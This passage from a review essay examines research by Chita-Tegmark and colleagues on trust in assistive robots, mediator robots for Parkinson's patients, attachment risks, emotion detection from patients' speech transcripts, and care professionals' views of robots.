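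This problem also affects her shopping study, which measured trust with a single item, on whether people trusted the robot's ability "to obey norms in a principled way". People in the evacuation study had rejected the word "principled", and the shopping study had no total score across several items to reduce the word's effect. The word does fit this robot about as well as it could fit any machine, because the robot ranks its rules and refuses to steal.

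The patient study and the follow-up on gender both used items adapted from a 1999 questionnaire by Mayer and Davis, who had studied how much employees trust their managers. One item in the patient study was whether people would let the robot "have control over my health care management", but the robot in the vignette only kept a record and read out a report. The researchers suggested that they found no effect on trust in that study because their two reports differed less than the polite and rude robots of an earlier study. That is plausible, but asking about control the robot did not have could also have hidden an effect.

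One remedy is to write questionnaires especially for robots. The Multidimensional Measure of Trust, by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, began with 62 items and now has 16, though one of them, "someone you can count on", sounds more suited to a person. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), its developers reported a test of reliability but none of validity. They showed that answers to the items were consistent with one another, but not that the items measure trust. Consistency is not enough, since answers to the office study's 24 items were almost perfectly consistent even though the items probably measured niceness.

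Esterwood, Bhatti and Robert, in *Old Wine in New Bottles*, doubt that robots need their own measures of trustworthiness. They see no compelling reason to prefer one kind of measure for a given kind of agent until there is evidence for it. The "not applicable" answers are some evidence against this view, but the stable total scores support it. An old questionnaire is probably good enough for most comparisons between two versions of a robot.

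Researchers have not settled on a questionnaire for measuring trust since then, at least for the people that assistive robots are mainly meant for. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* (Gul, Turner and Fuentes, 2025) reviewed 47 studies of older adults and their carers, published between 2013 and 2024. About half used established questionnaires, 18 used questions written for the particular study, and the reviewers found no agreement on which questionnaire was best. Fourteen of the studies used questionnaires about accepting or adopting technology as a stand-in for trust. Another included a question about whether people would be afraid of elderly relatives breaking something on the robot, which has little to do with trusting it.

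Gul and colleagues' review shows a more basic problem than the 2021 test did: two studies that both report "trust" may have measured different things, in which case averaging their results would mean little. The review does not repeat the 2021 test, because Gul and colleagues did not check whether older people thought the questions applied to robots.

### From described robots to real ones

Vignettes are good at isolating causes because a researcher can change one sentence of a robot's report and keep everything else the same, which is nearly impossible with a real robot in a clinic. They are also cheap enough to repeat in new settings, as the patient study did. Some are fairly realistic too. A doctor may well encounter a patient's robot only through a written report, so the participants in that study were doing something like the real task.

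The office scene is less realistic, because participants watched a robot scold somebody else and might react differently if it scolded them. They also had nothing to lose by trusting it. The higher trust in text than in speech suggests that written vignettes make robots seem better than they are, because readers imagine a better voice than the robot has. Readers probably also leave out the delays, misheard words and flat batteries.

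In *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation* (2025), people who judged a robot competent and dependable were more likely to delegate tasks to it, but emotional trust in the robot did not predict delegation. If that holds more widely, making a robot kinder could raise its trust scores without changing what people let it do.

Observing people's behavior is also an imperfect measure. Gul and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants followed a robot's instructions partly because they were keen to take part in research and saw the robot as an extension of the researchers. They recommend combining questionnaires with more objective measures and testing robots in people's homes. Of the 47 studies they reviewed, 23 had people interact with an actual robot, and only five of those took place in a home. Many of the participants were healthy older adults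 without the disabilities that assistive robots are meant to help with.

Vignettes also cannot show how people's reactions change as they live with a robot. After a month, a person may stop noticing the robot's kind phrases or come to depend on them. Chita-Tegmark discusses that kind of attachment in her conceptual papers, and her studies with Parkinson's patients and care workers involve people much closer to the problem than Mechanical Turk participants.

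## Proposals about robots in care, and studies with patients and care workers

Serious illness often leaves people lonelier, and loneliness makes their health worse. In *Assistive robots for the social management of health*, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2020) propose that robots could help break this cycle. Managing the social side of an illness means keeping up rewarding relationships, taking part in meaningful activities and getting help from people able to give it. The idea came from earlier work by Scheutz, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and Linda Tickle-Degnen, who studies occupational therapy at Tufts.

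Most researchers who build socially assistive robots think of the robot as someone's companion or coach. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz want a mediator, a robot that helps people deal with each other. They give it five jobs:

- changing how others see the person, for example by correcting a false impression that the illness creates
- adding to the person's own social behaviour, for example by showing an emotion that the person can't show
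- improving other people's behaviour, for example by alerting a carer who has become impatient
- giving a conversation some structure, for example by drawing in someone who is being left out
- making the person feel more at ease in company

### Parkinson's disease and the mediator robot

Parkinson's disease stiffens and slows the muscles. When this affects the face, doctors call it facial masking. A patient may be delighted to see her therapist and still look bored. Carers can mistake masking for apathy or dishonesty, as Briggs, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen noted in an earlier study with patients, and the relationship can break down as a result. Masking is therefore a social problem as well as a medical one, and a drug that eased a patient's tremor but left her face still would not solve it.

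A mediator robot could tell the therapist to judge the patient's mood by her words. It could also convey her pleasure through its own posture and movements, or signal to the therapist when he is rushing her. In a group, slow speech and trouble finding words make it hard for her to join the conversation. The robot could turn towards her to invite her to speak, which might make her dread company less.

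Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz found studies to support parts of this picture, though few involved Parkinson's patients. The most encouraging studies were about robots that give people something to talk about. In a Japanese care home, researchers left Paro, a robot seal pup, switched on in a public room for nine hours a day. Residents spent more time there, and their social networks became denser. In another home, more residents joined in discussions about Paro than about a visiting dog, but the home had organised group sessions around the robot and none around the dog. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz acknowledged that novelty may also explain much of the effect. If so, residents may talk about Paro less as they get used to it.

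The results for robots that intervene more actively are mixed. In one experiment, a robot suggested goals to a team playing a game, choosing either the goals that would raise the team's score the most or those that the weakest player could help with. The robot that focused on the score brought the teams closer together, though the researchers had expected the inclusive one to do so. In another study, nine older people watched videos of a robot stepping in when a patient and a carer disagreed. They approved when the robot enforced a safety rule, but otherwise found it judgmental and suggested that it quietly alert the carer instead of correcting the patient.

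Relatives looking after people with dementia wanted almost the opposite. They hoped the robot would act as a neutral third party and get the person to take their medicine, and some imagined it speaking in the doctor's voice. The two groups probably disagreed because the older viewers imagined the robot correcting them, while the relatives imagined it sparing them an argument. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz suggest deciding case by case how to balance help and autonomy. That is reasonable advice for a clinic, but a manufacturer still has to choose a default setting for that balance.

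The only study they could find on robots improving how others see a patient was their own vignette experiment on robots' reports. They wrote that its result also held for dieting, but this overstates the finding, since the dieter's ratings hardly rose. They were more careful about the dangers, warning that a carer who relies on a robot to point out signs of distress may stop noticing them unaided. Chita-Tegmark had warned about this kind of "enfeeblement" on FLI's podcast in 2017.

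### When people become attached to a robot

Attachment is a lasting emotional bond in which a person seeks closeness and comfort from another being or thing. Psychologists first studied it in infants and the adults who looked after them. A person attached to a robot wants that particular robot, turns to it when upset and misses it when it is gone. Someone can be fond of a robot vacuum cleaner and run it every day without being attached to it, if they would happily swap it for a better model.

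In *Examining attachment to robots* (2022), Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues weigh whether designers should encourage people to become attached to robots. People who are attached to a robot may interact with it more naturally, accept it more readily and benefit more from its help. They may also gain company and feel better. The mildest risk is that they use the robot badly, for example by refusing to replace it when it no longer works well. The more serious risks are one-sided emotional bonds, deception, and influence that the person doesn't notice.

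Some of the benefits and risks come from the same source. Suppose a lonely man does his exercises because he doesn't want to disappoint his robot. The same feeling could get him to pay for an upgrade he doesn't need. No design can make him persuadable only for his own good, so protecting him depends partly on limiting what the manufacturer may have the robot ask for.

A one-sided bond is not obviously bad in itself, since many people take comfort from a favourite singer who has never heard of them. It becomes dangerous when someone mistakenly believes that the robot cares, or loses interest in people who do. People with dementia are especially likely to form that mistaken belief, as Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz pointed out, and a robot that responds to touch could strengthen it.

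Law and colleagues recommend rethinking relationships with social robots to keep as many of the benefits as possible while limiting the harm. The mediator is one way to do that. It is meant to help people be company for each other, so they have less reason to treat it as company, and a carer who is present can notice when something is going wrong. But a mediator needs at least two people, so it is no use in the home of someone who has no visitors. A robot that shows a person's feelings and defends their reputation might also be easier to love than one that only chats.

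Language models have made this plan easier to carry out but harder to keep to. In 2020 robots were so poor at free conversation that Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz favoured scripted exercises. In one study they described, a robot operated by a hidden person led couples through counselling exercises. The couples reported more intimacy afterwards but found the robot's replies generic. A robot with a language model can now respond fluently to what someone tells it, without a hidden operator. It can also keep talking after the visitor has gone home, which makes it a companion even if its designers didn't intend it to be one.

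More recent research supports the idea that people can become attached to machines, but does not show how common or harmful this is. Neuroscience News reported on research that describes people's feelings about AI in terms of attachment anxiety and attachment avoidance, two patterns already known from human relationships. Avoidance means discomfort with closeness and a preference for emotional distance, so the research also suggests that some people resist the bond. Li and Xu (2026), in *Reflecting, Evoking, and Reshaping Connection*, a study of social robots in the home, note that users often regard these robots as machines or little more than toys, despite improvements in the technology.

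Questionnaires about attachment to AI need the same check that Chita-Tegmark and her colleagues applied to questionnaires about trust. If researchers borrow their questions from surveys about romantic partners, the answers may fall into familiar patterns partly because the questions were built around them. A high score also doesn't show that the attachment is harmful. A good test would be to give companions to some people at random, follow everyone for months, and then see how people cope after the companions are taken away. The 2022 warnings were about robots, so they don't show that she predicted companion chatbots, but the warnings that don't depend on a robot having a body apply to chatbots too.

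### Working out what a patient feels

Chita-Tegmark joined research on Parkinson's that was already under way. Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen (2014), in *Preserving Dignity in Patient Caregiver Relationships Using Moral Emotions and Robots*, described a project to build robots that would help carers understand what patients with masked faces were feeling. Such a robot must first work out the feeling itself, and Valenti, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues (2019), in *Using topic modeling to infer the emotional state of people*, tried to do this from the patient's words. They thought people read faces too automatically to stop when they should, which is a good reason to doubt that simply telling a therapist to ignore the face would work.

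The researchers used transcripts from an earlier trial, in which 117 people with Parkinson's had talked about an enjoyable or a frustrating experience from the past week. On average, the participants were about 66 and had been diagnosed seven years before. All were in the early to middle stages of the disease, and none was depressed. The software was used to identify from each transcript which kind of experience the person was describing.

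Valenti and colleagues compared two methods. One uses a dictionary of about 6,400 words and word stems that people have sorted into categories such as positive emotion and anger. Software counts the words in five emotional categories, and a classifier learns which counts go with which kind of experience.

The other method, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each transcript as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with different probabilities. The software infers the topics that would best explain the words, without being given them in advance. One transcript might be 70% family and 30% travel, and a classifier then learns which mixtures tend to be enjoyable. "My daughter brought the baby over on Sunday" contains no emotional word for the dictionary to count, but this method may still detect that babies mostly appear in happy stories.

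The researchers tested both methods on whole answers and on just the first 20 seconds. These are the shares they classified correctly:

| | Average length | Dictionary | Topic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 seconds | 13 words | 29% | 86% |
| Whole answer | 303 words | 74% | 56% |

If the two kinds of experience were about equally common, guessing would be right half the time, and the dictionary did worse than that on the short texts. The topic model did worse when given more text, possibly because people name their subject in the first sentence and then move on to other things. The researchers held back a tenth of the transcripts for testing, which is about 37 of the 366 longer ones, and with so few, 56% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

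Even a perfect score would show only that the software could identify which question the person was answering. People can tell a frustrating story cheerfully, especially a week later. A robot would also have to recognise speech, which the disease can make less clear, whereas this software worked from transcripts. A current language model would very likely judge the tone of the words better than both methods, but unclear speech would still be a problem.

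The team then built the model into a robot's control software. In *In Their Own Words*, Valenti, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues (2019) called the machine a "companion robot", a role that Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz wanted to move away from a few months later. Chita-Tegmark then co-wrote *Emotion Expression in a Socially Assistive Robot for Persons with Parkinson's disease* (Valenti, Bock and colleagues, 2020), which described a prototype robot that detects emotion in what someone says and expresses it through gestures.

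That paper describes how the prototype works, so it is evidence that engineers can build such a robot, but not that the robot helps anyone. A carer would have to understand that when the robot slumps, the patient is sad, and keep looking at the patient while the robot moved. Patients may not always want the help either. Most people can stay polite while annoyed, and a robot that acts out their annoyance takes that choice away. Patients would at least need a way to switch it off mid-conversation.

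### What care professionals would hand over

For *Robots in healthcare as envisioned by care professionals* (2022), Soljacic, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues interviewed 32 people over Zoom for about an hour each between September 2020 and June 2021. They spoke to twelve chaplains, ten social workers, six doctors, a dentist, a medical student and two professors of public health. They found most participants through university directories, and most of the social workers also taught. They interviewed no nurses or home care aides, who do much of the washing, feeding and lifting that people hope robots will take over, so the study is more useful for its ideas than as evidence of what the care workforce wants.

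The interviewers deliberately kept the word "robot" vague. Some people pictured C-3PO from *Star Wars* or Rosie, the robot maid in *The Jetsons*. Others thought of vacuum cleaners, and one described a shop's machine for crushing empty bottles. Another said that a phone app could detect a fall as well as a robot could.

Their suggestions ranged from mowing the lawn to turning patients in bed to prevent sores and helping Muslims bow and prostrate themselves in prayer. The non-physical tasks they suggested most often were reminders and advice about daily habits. A social worker who saw clients once every week or two wanted a robot to remind them what they had agreed to do between visits. A chaplain imagined an AI that would give people a weekly spiritual score card, including how long they had watched television and how much they had talked about themselves, which would require the AI to listen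 to every conversation they had.

Many of the interviewees, above all the chaplains and social workers, firmly opposed using robots as counsellors in a crisis. A hospital chaplain who often comforted bereaved families asked about the parents of a dying child, "would you want a robot to roll in and say the prayers". The chaplain is probably right to object, because the parents may need to know that the person beside them understands death, although people do tend to think that their own job is the one a machine can't do.

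A social worker was more open to using machines for less extreme problems, because building rapport with a person can be hard and a robot might be free of bias. The point about rapport is sound, and some couples in the counselling study also valued a robot that did not judge them. The hope about bias is too optimistic, because software can learn bias from human records.

Soljacic and colleagues were encouraged that the professionals, like researchers in the field, saw a place for robots in social and emotional care. Some of that agreement probably came from the interview, which asked how a robot could help with social and emotional matters. When asked about the pandemic, only one participant mentioned a robot for social contact, even though isolation was a serious problem at the time. The others talked about deliveries, testing, vaccines and protection from infection.

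Very few of the suggestions were for a mediator. The closest were that a robot could help a conversation along or tell a visually impaired person where to look during one. The professionals mostly wanted robots to take over routine work so that people had more time for each other. One social worker, whose mother had had aides at home, imagined a robot cleaning and helping with the shower while the aides kept her mother company.

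This is a simpler way to protect human contact than Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz's proposal, because the robot doesn't have to understand anyone's feelings. But it depends on how employers use the time it saves. An agency that buys a robot to help with showers may simply shorten the aide's visit. The shower may also have been when the aide and the patient talked, and Soljacic and colleagues recognised that help with a physical task can be a comfort too.

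Almost everyone who discussed companionship accepted some emotional support from a robot, as long as the robot did not become the person's only company. That condition is hardest to meet for people who have no other company. One chaplain did not want to take away a carer who might be someone's only human connection, but conceded that some people need support, "however it comes".
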